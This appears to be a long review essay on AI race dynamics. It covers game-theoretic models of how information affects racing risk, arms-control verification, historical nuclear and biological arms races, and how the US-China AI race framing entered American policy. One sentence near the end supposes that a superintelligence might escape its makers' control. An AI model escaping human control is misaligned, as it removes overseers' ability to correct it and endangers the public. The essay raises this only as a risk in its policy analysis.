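Learning about the rival doubles the risk when the teams are nearly level and removes it when they are far apart. On average, it raises the risk in this example. The relative increase is larger when skill matters more. If *µ* is 10, the average risk is about 1% when each team knows only its own capability and 10% when each also knows its rival's. This is because a disaster is likely without that knowledge only if both teams happen to be weak, which is rare, while with it a disaster is likely whenever the teams are close together.

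Armstrong and colleagues write in their abstract that the danger increases the more teams know about each other. Their formulas don't always support this, as they acknowledge later in the paper. If *e* is 0.5 and *µ* is 1, the average risk is 56% when each team knows only its own capability and 42% when each knows both teams' capabilities. The risk is always lowest when teams know no one's capability, including their own. In 2013 they thought AI research was close to that condition, because organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. A company that has since trained several generations of models knows much more about what capability it can get for a given amount of spending.

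The number of teams also matters. With five teams, and *e* and *µ* again at 1 and 2, the risk is 60% if nobody knows anything and 67% in the other two cases. So if the real competitors are a dozen companies rather than two governments, what they know about each other may make little difference.

### When knowing about a rival reduces the risk

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck. A state whose score is higher by *d* wins with probability 1/(1 + *e*^(−*md*)), where *e* is now the mathematical constant and *m* is how decisive the race is. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55% chance of winning if *m* is 1, 77% if *m* is 6 and 98% if *m* is 20.

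If the race is highly decisive and the states are bitter enemies, the average risk is higher when both states' capabilities are public than when each state knows only its own. If the race is less decisive, making both capabilities public lowers the risk. In the paper's main example, with enmity at 0.9 and *µ* at 1.44, the effect reverses at *m* = 6.

Closely matched states gain most from cutting corners when luck plays little part in who wins the race. As luck matters more, they gain less and quickly become more careful. A weak state that doesn't know its rival's strength changes its behaviour much less. It may keep gambling in a race it would have given up if it had known how far behind it was.

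However, the difference can be small. For the same enmity and *µ*, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas, which describe a race without luck, give a risk of about 49% whether each state knows both states' capabilities or only its own.

Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that public knowledge is better early in a race, when nobody is sure what works, and that private knowledge is safer near the end. A government would find this advice awkward to follow, because if it published freely for years and then stopped, its rivals might conclude that it was close to winning.

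It is also hard to say how decisive the AI race is. The uncertainty *σ* in Roussel and colleagues' model is 1/*m*, so their main setting of *σ* = 0.1 means *m* = 10. They chose that value without measuring it.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their results with historical cases. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik publicly when the two superpowers were close in capability, and a space race followed. South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret, and its rivals did not race to match it. The authors picked one case for each combination of capability gap and secrecy, so the cases hardly test the model.

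*Safety Not Guaranteed* presents another model in which, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues, a larger gap between rivals reduces the risk when enmity is low but increases it when enmity is high. If that is right, showing China how far behind it is might make it more reckless, provided its leaders feared an American victory enough.

These results assume that only the winner can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser's tests are dangerous, as they could well be with AI. The risk is then higher whatever the rivals know, because each state gets less of the benefit of its own caution.

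### Why states hide their strength

Neither model explains why states keep secrets, because both take what the rivals know as given. But the first model's payoffs suggest that a state should want to reveal a long lead and hide a short one. When *e* is 1, the stronger team's payoff equals its safety level. With capabilities of 1.8 and 0.4, that payoff rises from 0.9 when each team knows only its own capability to 1 when both teams know both capabilities. With capabilities of 1.2 and 1.0, it falls from 0.6 to 0.2.

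This supports the charge that racing rewards secrecy, but only in close races. It also creates a problem for a state that hides its strength, because a rival that understands the incentive can take silence as a sign that the state's lead is small.

Meirowitz and Sartori, whom Emery-Xu and colleagues cite, argue that states also prefer to keep their capabilities private to get better terms in negotiations, even when secrecy makes war more likely.

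Rivals have to guess at a secretive state's capabilities, and a cautious defence ministry will guess high. The standard example is the American belief in a "missile gap" in the 1950s. A state that overestimates its rival may spend less on safety than it would if it knew the truth. Such mistakes are especially likely with AI because its capabilities are hard to measure. Rendall and colleagues expect rivals to reach different conclusions about how AI affects the balance of power, and add that a state could enter a confrontation without knowing that hackers had compromised its systems.

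### The trade-off between transparency and security

An obvious remedy for secrecy is to let the rival inspect. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains that states often refuse because inspectors who can see whether a country is breaking an agreement can usually also see other things, such as how to attack it.

In their model, one state might arm secretly and another monitors it. Let *λ* be the chance that secret arming succeeds in a given period, and *τ* the chance that the monitor detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. Let *G* be what the cheat gains by succeeding, compared with being caught, and *S* the most the other state can offer as a reward for keeping the agreement. Leaving aside the cost of the weapons, cheating does not pay if

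[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ *λG*

The left side is the reward multiplied by the chance of losing it. It includes *λ* because a new weapon becomes visible once it exists. Suppose *S* is 4 and *G* is 20. If secret arming has a 10% chance of succeeding, monitoring must catch at least 44% of attempts. If the chance is 15%, monitoring must catch at least 71%.

There is also an upper limit on how much inspections can reveal before the monitoring state would do better to attack or build up its own forces than to keep the agreement. If inspections reach that limit when they catch 60% of attempts, an agreement is possible in the first example but not in the second.

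Coe and Vaynman show that if inspections revealed nothing except cheating, some level of inspection would always be enough to sustain an agreement, however tempting it was to cheat. If the other side saw a breakout immediately, it would be no worse off than if there had been no agreement. The fear that a rival would cheat therefore can't explain on its own why an agreement is impossible. Someone who says that China would cheat on a pause must also explain why neither country could safely allow inspections good enough to detect cheating.

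Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspectors. The office responsible for hiding the programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, whom the United States was trying to overthrow. In captured recordings, he and his officials discuss the danger that inspections posed to the regime. Senior American officials took his obstruction as evidence that he was hiding weapons.

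Some weapons are much easier to check than others. Between the world wars the great powers agreed to limit battleships, which took years to build in dockyards where spies could see them. They could not agree to limit aircraft, because civilian factories could switch to making bombers and Britain feared that inspectors would discover how low its military stocks were.

Better inspection methods can also help. When the superpowers negotiated a ban on intermediate-range missiles in the 1980s, the United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised it could not accept them itself. It later devised a sensor that could recognise a banned missile at a missile factory without revealing details of the others. Soviet leaders concluded that their generals had resisted inspections largely to hide incompetence. So part of the obstacle had been a mistaken belief about how much inspections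 would reveal.

In *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), Vaynman argues that the uncertainty after a change of leader or social unrest can make rivals more willing to sign arms control agreements.

### Inspecting AI

AI is harder to inspect than missiles because military and civilian systems look alike and an inspector would learn about much more than AI. Vaynman and Volpe argue that these two problems put AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. In Kreps and colleagues' collection, they suggest that an army could convert a civilian system to military use by retraining its software, perhaps in hours. Their earlier paper *Dual Use Deception* (2023) compared the major weapons technologies of the past 150 years on the same two points.

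They therefore reject the popular idea of an international agency for AI modelled on the one that inspects nuclear plants. An inspector at a nuclear power station learns little about a country's tanks or aircraft. But checking a general-purpose AI model would probably mean disclosing secrets that a rival would want to steal, including its algorithms, its training data and how its owners use it.

But Vaynman and Volpe also think governments can make military AI easier to recognise. In the 1960s the superpowers deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in similar ways. By the 1970s the missiles were in hardened underground silos while the rockets still stood above ground, so the two were easy to tell apart. Vaynman and Volpe want the leading states and companies to form a "cartel" that would require military AI to carry digital watermarks, use special chips or run on separate networks.

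This proposal would make military AI visible without limiting how capable any AI became. Its proponents say it can work only if any advantage from cheating is small and short-lived, and if the first country to reach AGI could not eliminate its rivals. People who believe that AGI would bring a decisive advantage don't think these conditions hold, so the proposal is least useful in the case where the race argument is strongest.

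A limit on training all frontier models would avoid part of the problem, because inspectors would only have to measure how much compute each country used for training, not tell military models from civilian ones. Like battleships and unlike aircraft, large data centres are big, slow to build and hard to hide. But a data centre looks the same from outside whether it is training a new model or serving customers. Verification would be much easier if engineers could build an equivalent of the missile-factory sensor that reported how much training took place without revealing anything about the model. Vaynman and Volpe cite research on technical ways to limit disclosure, but they still expect the security costs of inspecting AI to outweigh the benefits.

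### What to reveal and what to hide

Together, these models predict that a race is most dangerous when two bitter rivals are nearly level, small advantages decide the outcome, and they can see each other's progress but have no agreement. More secrecy might make that race safer. But if the same rivals had agreed to limit training, secrecy could ruin the agreement, because each would suspect the other of cheating.

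Whether secrecy or openness is harmful depends partly on what information is involved. An agreement requires each side to know that the other is keeping the limit. It may not require either side to know how good the other's best model is, and it certainly doesn't require them to share their methods.

In the models, a state can show its strength without making its rival any stronger. This is difficult with AI, because a company that releases an AI system shows how good it is but also lets competitors learn from it through distillation. In the earlier example, public knowledge removed all the risk for two teams with capabilities of 1.8 and 0.4. If the weaker team used what it learned to reach 1.6, the risk would be 80%. In Kreps and colleagues' collection, Karl Mueller similarly warns that sharing technology may reduce a rival's suspicions but also tends to increase its ability to attack.

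A leader can still offer knowledge in exchange for a rival's restraint. In *The IAEA Solution*, the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in return. But the two sides must first trust each other enough to make the deal, and Armstrong and colleagues accept that the secrecy they recommend for some races can prevent that trust from developing.

Coe and Vaynman suggest having a third party inspect both sides and report only whether each is complying. This could expose cheating without telling either side how close the race is. For AI, though, the inspector might have to see both countries' most valuable secrets, and each country would have to trust it never to pass them on.

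## Historical cases from nuclear and biological arms competition

Governments have faced these problems before with nuclear and biological weapons. In five cases between 1939 and the end of the Cold War, someone urged a state to hold back while others warned about a rival. The record now shows what each government believed about that rival and how accurate the belief was.

### Szilard's campaign and the missing papers

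In January 1939, physicists in America learned that a uranium nucleus can split when a neutron hits it. If each split released more neutrons, these could split other nuclei in a chain reaction and perhaps cause an enormous explosion. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, wanted physicists outside the dictatorships to stop publishing on the subject. In *Scientists with a secret*, Weart reconstructs his campaign from letters, telegrams and interviews. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, first answered "Nuts!" Both men wanted to be cautious, but Fermi thought this meant playing down the chance of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it meant assuming one would happen.

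By early April Szilard and his friends had won the cooperation of Fermi, Niels Bohr, a competing laboratory in Washington and leading physicists in Britain. Under their plan, physicists would send papers to journals as usual to establish who had made each discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them and only cooperating laboratories would see copies.

Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris refused to join the pact to withhold results. Joliot believed in open science and thought a bomb was many years away, if anyone could build one at all. He doubted that every laboratory would keep such an unusual pact, and his group might lose credit, and then money for research on nuclear power, if others published first. A mistaken press report also made it look as if the Americans were already leaking their results. On 22 April his group published an estimate that each split nucleus released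 three to four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible, and scientists in Britain and Germany soon alerted their governments.

Some of Joliot's reasons fit a trust dilemma, in which each player will hold back only if the others do. But he also thought copies would reach Germany whatever the laboratories promised, and trusting his colleagues would not have resolved that concern.

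Secrecy succeeded a year later, when Germany was conquering France. Columbia persuaded Fermi not to publish a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. German scientists measured carbon themselves, wrongly concluded that it would not work, and relied on a rare form of hydrogen that they never had enough of. Weart thinks that publishing the measurement might conceivably have changed the course of the war. In June 1940, without government involvement, the physicist Gregory Breit persuaded journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them, and within weeks his committee controlled everything American physicists published on the subject.

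The Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American journals had stopped carrying papers on nuclear physics. According to The New York Review of Books, he correctly inferred that there was a secret project and wrote to Stalin in April 1942 to urge a Soviet one, but the letter probably would not have been enough on its own. Stalin's spies had already told him more. One in London confirmed in September 1941 that Britain had decided to build a bomb, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995). Stalin let nuclear research resume in September 1942 but made it a high industrial priority only after Hiroshima, as Physics Today's *History of the Soviet atomic industry* recounts.

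Open publication had also helped the Soviet Union. When V.A. Maslov urged the Soviet defence commissar to pursue atomic weapons in February 1941, his letter relied mostly on papers published abroad. Censoring such papers kept the details from rivals, but it also showed them that there was something worth hiding.

### The German bomb

Szilard feared a German bomb so much that he helped start the American project by drafting the letter that Albert Einstein sent to President Roosevelt in August 1939. According to the historian Alex Wellerstein's Nuclear Secrecy Blog, Allied officials' fear of the German programme peaked in mid-1942. That June, Arthur Compton, who ran the Chicago laboratory, warned that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they should be expected to drop atomic bombs in 1943, a year before America's were due. Compton had no intelligence about German work and assumed that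 German physicists were as capable and well informed as his own. The warning also supported his request for a larger programme.

German physicists knew roughly what the Americans knew. But at about the time Compton was writing, Germany decided not to prioritize building a bomb, because the effort looked too large for a country at war and nobody else seemed likely to succeed.

By the end of 1943 British intelligence had concluded that the German nuclear programme was making no real progress. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, replied in January 1944 that he could not accept this as final while some facts remained unexplained. The difficulty was real, because failing to find a project does not prove that there isn't one. Wellerstein adds that the uncertainty was convenient for Groves, since even a small chance of a German bomb could justify nearly anything.

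In November 1944 Samuel Goudsmit reached the same conclusion as the British. He was the scientific head of Alsos, a mission that followed the Allied armies and searched German laboratories. Groves seems to have kept some doubt until the spring of 1945, when the Allies had seized Germany's materials and scientists.

The project did not slow down, because it had acquired other purposes. One was to use the bomb against Japan, which was not close to building its own. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at Los Alamos, where the Allies designed the bomb, recalled in *Leaving the Bomb Project* that Groves said at dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat left at the end of that year because there was no German bomb to deter. Holdren, in *Retrospective*, calls him the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds. According to Pugwash History's *Rotblat*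 (2009), security officers compiled a thick file accusing him of being a spy, and he was not allowed to tell his colleagues why he was leaving. In July 1945 Szilard organised a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb on Japan before offering public terms of surrender, but it apparently never reached Truman.

The Germans were just as wrong about the Americans. Werner Heisenberg, the key figure in the German project, worried early on that America would get a bomb first, according to Plokhy in *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb*. But when his British captors told him about Hiroshima, he suggested "some dilettante in America" had bluffed the authorities, according to transcripts quoted in *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project* (2013).

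Compton's fear was reasonable in 1942, and the Allies would have been reckless to ignore it. But neither Groves nor anyone above him had decided in advance what evidence would justify stopping.

### The hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, much sooner than most Americans had expected. Some physicists, especially Edward Teller, wanted to respond with a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb, which could be hundreds of times more powerful than an atomic bomb. The US Atomic Energy Commission asked its General Advisory Committee for advice. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos during the war, chaired the committee.

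All eight members at the General Advisory Committee's meeting opposed an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb. They thought it could be used only to kill civilians on a vast scale, and that its explosive power had no upper limit. They did not object on the grounds that it would fail, since their report of 30 October put the chance of producing it within five years at better than even (General Advisory Committee, 1949).

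Six members of the committee, including Oppenheimer and James Conant, the president of Harvard, signed a majority annex recommending that America never build the hydrogen bomb. They answered the race argument by saying that an American programme would not deter a Soviet one, and that if the Soviets used the weapon, America could retaliate with comparable effect using its large stock of atomic bombs. Fermi and Isidor Rabi signed a minority annex that called the weapon "an evil thing considered in any light" and proposed inviting other nations to join a pledge not to develop it. They thought America could probably detect a rival's test from a distance, even without inspectors, and the committee believed that no one could know whether a design worked without testing it.

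The two annexes correspond to the two thresholds in Roussel and colleagues' model. The majority would hold back even if the Soviets went ahead, while the report describes the minority's commitment as conditional on Moscow's response. Both groups could accept restraint because they thought that coming second would not be disastrous for a country with so many atomic bombs.

Truman decided to go ahead with the hydrogen bomb on 31 January 1950. According to R. Gordon Arneson, then the State Department's adviser on atomic energy, Truman asked whether the Russians could do it and, when told they could, said that America had no choice. Holloway, in *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets*, writes that the bomb's supporters had won by arguing that the Soviet Union might well be ahead.

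The Soviet Union was trying to build a hydrogen bomb, but it was not ahead of America. Soviet officials discussed a superbomb on 24 October 1945, days after the London *Times* reported a physicist's remarks about one, according to Physics Today (1996). American secrets passed on by the spy Klaus Fuchs had helped prompt their interest. The early design he described did not work, though Soviet physicists kept trying to make it work until early 1954. They also invented a different design, the "layer cake", which they tested in August 1953. America had tested its first hydrogen bomb in November 1952, and the Soviet Union tested one comparable to the later American designs in 1955. The American advisers had thought it "by no means certain" that the Soviets would have a hydrogen bomb within ten years, which was too hopeful. America had no information about the Soviet programme until the 1953 test,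 so both the advisers and their opponents had little evidence.

Whether American restraint would have changed anything is still disputed. Holloway finds that Soviet leaders watched the American programme closely and that Truman's decision made their own work more urgent. *Thermonuclear Milestones* (Goncharov, 1996) records that within four days a committee in Moscow discussed how to advance the Soviet hydrogen bomb, and that on 26 February the government ordered its development. But The Independent, reviewing Holloway's history of the Soviet bomb, concluded that the idea of stopping the race through restraint was "hollow" because Soviet research had its own momentum. Andrei Sakharov, who devised the layer cake and later became a dissident, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have seen an American halt as either a trick or a sign of weakness, and would have carried on in both cases.

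These findings are compatible, because in Richardson's equations a country can both react to its rival's weapons and have its own reasons to build. American restraint would then have slowed the Soviet programme without stopping it. The important question is how much America would have risked by waiting. In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, the physicist Herbert York, the first director of America's second weapons laboratory, compared what happened with what he thought would most probably have happened if Truman had said no, and with the worst he thought plausible. He judged that the committee had been basically right, because America would have had time to catch up and a large atomic arsenal in the meantime.

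### Oppenheimer's security hearing

The Atomic Energy Commission's General Advisory Committee had asked the government to declassify enough information about the hydrogen bomb for a public statement. But the committee's report stayed secret until 1974, so Americans could not read the strongest official case for restraint until almost 25 years after Truman rejected it.

Oppenheimer gave up his opposition to the hydrogen bomb after 1951, when Teller's work made it clear that one could be built. Milestone Documents' *General Advisory Committee Report on the Building of the H-Bomb* attributes this largely to his belief that the Soviets would eventually make one. The Atomic Energy Commission nevertheless suspended his security clearance in December 1953. Most of the charges concerned his communist associations before and during the war, but one was that he had opposed the hydrogen bomb, even after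 Truman decided to pursue it, and had discouraged other scientists from working on it.

In the spring of 1954, a three-man board found Oppenheimer loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance. The majority called his conduct over the hydrogen bomb disturbing. The commission upheld the result by four votes to one, citing his character and associations and saying that it was not relying on his opinions about the bomb. He had lied to security officers during the war, and the other signatories of 1949 faced no such hearing, so his advice for restraint does not fully explain the decision. Still, any scientist who followed the case could see prosecutors using a man's confidential advice against him. The US Department of Energy annulled the decision in 2022, long after his death.

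### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and that October the same type of rocket launched Sputnik. A year later American intelligence estimated that the Soviets could have 100 ICBMs in 1960 and 500 by 1961 or 1962. The newspaper columnist Joseph Alsop expected 1,000 by 1961. John F. Kennedy repeated such warnings in the Senate and made the "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign.

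President Eisenhower doubted that there was a missile gap. American U-2 spy planes had found little sign of a large Soviet missile force, but they had photographed only part of the country, and the flights ended when the Soviets shot one down in May 1960. Because the photographs were secret, Eisenhower could not use them to answer his critics. He looked complacent, and his vice-president, Richard Nixon, narrowly lost the election to Kennedy. Meanwhile the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, hid his country's weakness, as the models of secrecy would predict, by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages.

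Satellite photographs settled the argument over how many missiles the Soviet Union had. In August 1960 an American aircraft caught the first capsule of film dropped by a Corona satellite, and that one mission covered more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights combined. Soviet ICBMs were too bulky to move except by rail, so analysts knew to look along railway lines. In September 1961 a new intelligence estimate put the number of Soviet ICBM launchers at 10 to 25. Historians most often put the number lower still, at four. The 1958 projection had been too high by a factor of about a hundred.

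The US estimate of the Soviet missile force was based mainly on how many missiles Soviet industry could build, but Khrushchev had decided to build very few of the first type and wait for a better one. Similarly, an estimate of how fast China could develop AI does not show how fast its leaders have chosen to go.

The build-up continued after the error was corrected. Kennedy's administration deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles, in addition to those on submarines. In October 1961 his deputy defence secretary, Roswell Gilpatric, announced that America was far stronger than the Soviet Union. A year later Khrushchev was installing missiles in Cuba, and many historians think he did so partly to make up for the weakness the Americans had exposed. If they are right, exposing a bitter rival's weakness led it to take more risks, as some of the information models predict.

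### Biological weapons

The case that best supports the race argument began on 25 November 1969, when President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons. It would destroy its stocks and keep only defensive research, and Nixon asked for nothing in return.

The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson argued in Washington that the United States should give up biological weapons. The country already had nuclear weapons and did not need germs, he said, and by developing germ weapons it was showing poorer countries a cheap way to kill on a large scale. Many officials also doubted that biological weapons had much military use. These officials knew little about what the Soviet Union was doing.

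The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, banned countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons but provided for no inspections. A state that suspected another of cheating could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then greatly expanded its weapons programme. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian medicine producer while developing weapons from anthrax, plague and smallpox. The whole programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments learned its scale only after Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist, defected to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted the programme's existence in 1992.

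One large clue to the secret Soviet biological weapons program had come in April 1979, when anthrax spores leaked from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and Matthew Meselson, the best-known advocate of restraint, found this plausible for years. In 1992 he led an expedition to the city that disproved it by showing that the victims had been downwind of the plant. The people who distrusted the Soviet Union had been right, and Meselson had been wrong for more than a decade.

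Meselson's original argument has held up better. America still had its nuclear deterrent, the Soviet Union never attacked it with biological weapons, and there is little reason to think that having its own would have made America safer. America could tolerate Soviet cheating because biological weapons were not decisive. People who expect superintelligence to be decisive could not tolerate such cheating, so for them a hidden programme as large as the Soviet one is a good reason to refuse any pause that nobody can check.

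Ken Alibek, deputy head of the Soviet bioweapons agency Biopreparat until he emigrated to America in 1992, wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were lying about having ended their biological weapons programme. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, later reported that American intelligence had fed Moscow false information suggesting that the programme continued in secret. No one has shown how much this influenced Soviet decisions, and the Soviet military had other reasons to continue its own programme. But if Garthoff is right, one part of the American government was undermining a policy of restraint that another part had adopted.

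### The 1972 limits on missiles

By the late 1960s each superpower could destroy the other even after being attacked first. Missile defences threatened this balance, because a country that thought it could shoot down a weakened retaliation might be tempted to strike first. Some American analysts believed that the Soviets were building a nationwide missile defence. The system turned out to be designed to stop aircraft, but fear of it had strengthened the case for putting several warheads on each American missile.

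When Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, met the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, in 1967, he urged him to limit missile defences. Kosygin dismissed the idea because he saw nothing wrong with a country protecting itself. Five years later the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which allowed each side two defended sites with 100 interceptors each. The two countries soon cut the limit to one site each. An interim agreement from the same talks (SALT I) froze the number of missile launchers, when the Soviet Union had about 1,600 for ICBMs and the United States had 1,054. The Soviet refusal was therefore not permanent, but Kosygin's government changed its position only after the United States had begun building its own defence.

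Under the treaty, neither the United States nor the Soviet Union had to admit inspectors. Each would count the other's launchers by satellite, and both promised not to interfere with the satellites or hide what the other side needed to check. This largely avoided the trade-off between transparency and security, because the satellites were already overhead and their pictures of missile silos revealed little that was new to the other side. The treaty also restricted the giant radars needed for a nationwide missile defence, which took years to build. In 1983 an American satellite photographed such a radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the treaty did not allow one. The Soviets denied the violation, admitted it in 1989 and never finished the radar.

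The SALT I agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union limited only what satellites could count. They capped missile launchers but not the warheads on each missile, and both countries' warhead totals rose for years. The Senate approved one of the agreements, the ABM Treaty, by 88 votes to 2, but the American negotiators later came under political pressure. Henry Jackson, a Democratic senator who thought SALT I favoured the Soviets, pressed for changes at the US arms control agency, which lost many of its senior staff in 1973. The ABM Treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

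### How far the comparison with AI goes

These five cases can disprove general claims. The ABM Treaty is a counterexample to the claim that arms agreements between enemies never work, as Biopreparat is to the claim that a rival will follow a good example. But the cases cannot show how often states overestimate their rivals or how often treaties fail. Historians know them well partly because something dramatic happened in them, and a quiet decision not to build a weapon leaves fewer records. All five also involve the United States, and in four the rival was the Soviet Union, which was poorer and more closed than China is now.

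The nuclear case also bears on whether the first country to build a powerful technology gains a decisive advantage. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years, yet it neither prevented a Soviet bomb nor imposed its will on Moscow. Advocates of racing could reply that it had few bombs at first, or that a superintelligence would be far more powerful than atomic bombs.

Private companies build frontier AI models, but governments owned the weapons in these cases once serious production began. That let Truman start the hydrogen bomb programme, and Nixon end the biological weapons programme, each with a single directive. A 2024 proposal for a "Manhattan Project" for AGI would bring AI closer to that kind of government control. Until something like it happens, the laboratories of 1939 are a better precedent for AI companies than the superpowers are. The laboratories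 competed for credit and money, no government had authority over all of them, and one refusal was enough to end the pact to withhold papers. Szilard later suggested paying young physicists extra to make up for the papers they could not publish, but an AI company that withheld a model would give up far more than those physicists did.

Nuclear weapons were slower to copy than AI models are. Goncharov notes that the first Soviet atomic bomb duplicated the American one dropped on Nagasaki, but even with the design, the Soviets needed four years after the war to produce the fissile material and build the bomb. Someone who stole a frontier model's parameters could run it as soon as they had enough chips. A lead in AI is therefore easier to lose, whether or not the leader slows down, and racing to extend it gains the leader less than it did with nuclear weapons.

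AI has no equivalent of missile silos that can be counted. Even a full count of data centres would miss part of what makes a model capable, because better algorithms get more out of the same chips. An agreement that limited only compute might leave a gap similar to that in the 1972 limits on missile launchers, which didn't prevent more warheads from being added to each launcher.

A superintelligence might escape its makers' control, a danger Truman did not face with the hydrogen bomb. The nearest parallel in these cases is the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk, which killed citizens of the country that had made the weapon. Soviet security officers confiscated the hospital records, and the programme continued for another decade.

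## Policy documents and the question of whether China is racing

The claim that China is trying to build superintelligence before the United States requires evidence about what Chinese leaders want. The long plans that China publishes for its technology industries provide some. The American belief in a race began before anyone outside a few companies took superintelligence seriously.

### How the race framing entered American policy

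In 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published a plan to make China a world leader in AI by 2030. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* dates American fears of losing to China from that year. The contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS soon compared the contest to the space race in a sponsored article in The Atlantic. Also in 2017, according to The New Yorker, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government money to keep up. One official later concluded this was a sales pitch.

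Most early talk of a race was about narrower things than AGI. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told senators that restricting work on facial recognition would put American companies behind Chinese ones. In 2021 a national commission led by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, asked for five times as much military spending on AI and tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment. The US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute (2021) described the two countries' pursuit of high technology as a race "without end (hopefully)". In October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Biden administration restricted sales of advanced chips to China.

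After ChatGPT, officials and think tanks in Washington became interested in the ideas that AGI was near, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever built it first would dominate permanently. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, combined all three in his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He expected the Chinese Communist Party to recognise the importance of AGI, wrote that the survival of the free world was at stake, and wanted America to spend a trillion dollars on computing and electricity. As Rendall and colleagues explain, he hoped that America would then get far enough ahead to negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. He then started an investment fund that invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres and reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion.

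In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, formally recommended that the government set up "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commission has no power to start such a programme, but it put into an official report an idea that had until then circulated mainly in essays and company pitches. Seven years earlier, Altman had told officials that China had a Manhattan Project for AGI.

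On 20 January 2025, Donald Trump returned to office and revoked Biden's order on AI safety, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, said R1 had shown that the race was very competitive and that Trump had been right to revoke an order that "hamstrung American AI companies". But R1 can hardly have been the reason for the revocation, since it came out the same day, so Sacks was using the race to defend a policy the administration had already chosen.

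The White House published its AI Action Plan in July 2025. Its first line describes the United States as in a race for "global dominance" in AI. The administration promised to remove regulations, speed up data centre construction, discourage state AI laws and buy more AI for the government, especially for the Defense Department. The administration had little interest in a race to AGI. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction", and Sacks defined winning as a world that "runs on the American technology stack", which makes the race a competition for customers.

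The Biden and Trump administrations have both spoken of a race but drawn opposite conclusions about chips. Biden's officials feared that China might reach AGI first and tried to deny it the hardware. Trump's officials have let Nvidia sell China some advanced chips, including the H200, and Sacks has argued that it is better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to learn to make its own. Rendall and colleagues infer from this that the American government has not been racing consistently either. The sales are hard to reconcile with the most alarming form of the race argument, since a government that expected the winner to gain a decisive advantage would have little reason to sell its rival chips that would help it win.

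### Who built the story

In *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies AI risk, concludes that the idea of China racing for superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". In April 2026 he, Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim published *When the Chips Are Down*, a paper about how technology companies have used this idea to win export controls, military contracts and lighter regulation.

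The article in Transformer, by one of the paper's four authors, shows the kind of material the paper relies on. It draws on executives' essays, congressional testimony, newspaper advertisements, campaign websites and companies' submissions to the government, and compares what each speaker claimed about China with what the speaker wanted. For example, when the White House invited comments on its AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and in every proposal, including one for looser copyright rules on training data. The day after Trump's inauguration, Alexandr Wang, the head of Scale AI, which already had a $249 million contract with the Defense Department, took out a full-page advertisement in The Washington Post to tell Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". The article then compares the American picture of China with Chinese plans and spending, and quotes specialists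 on Chinese policy who think the picture is wrong.

This is good evidence that companies found the story useful. Rendall and colleagues compare it to earlier cases in which groups with inside information and something to gain exaggerated foreign threats. But selected examples can't show how much of the race talk came from industry, and other researchers divide the responsibility differently. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, a review of the academic and policy literature by He and Heeks, found that the framing came largely from state actors and policy commentators who saw AI as a matter of national security. AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* puts more emphasis on the companies, which gain government patronage from an arms race. The dispute may have no clear answer because the two groups overlap so much. Schmidt's commission, for example, was a public body with many members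 from the industry.

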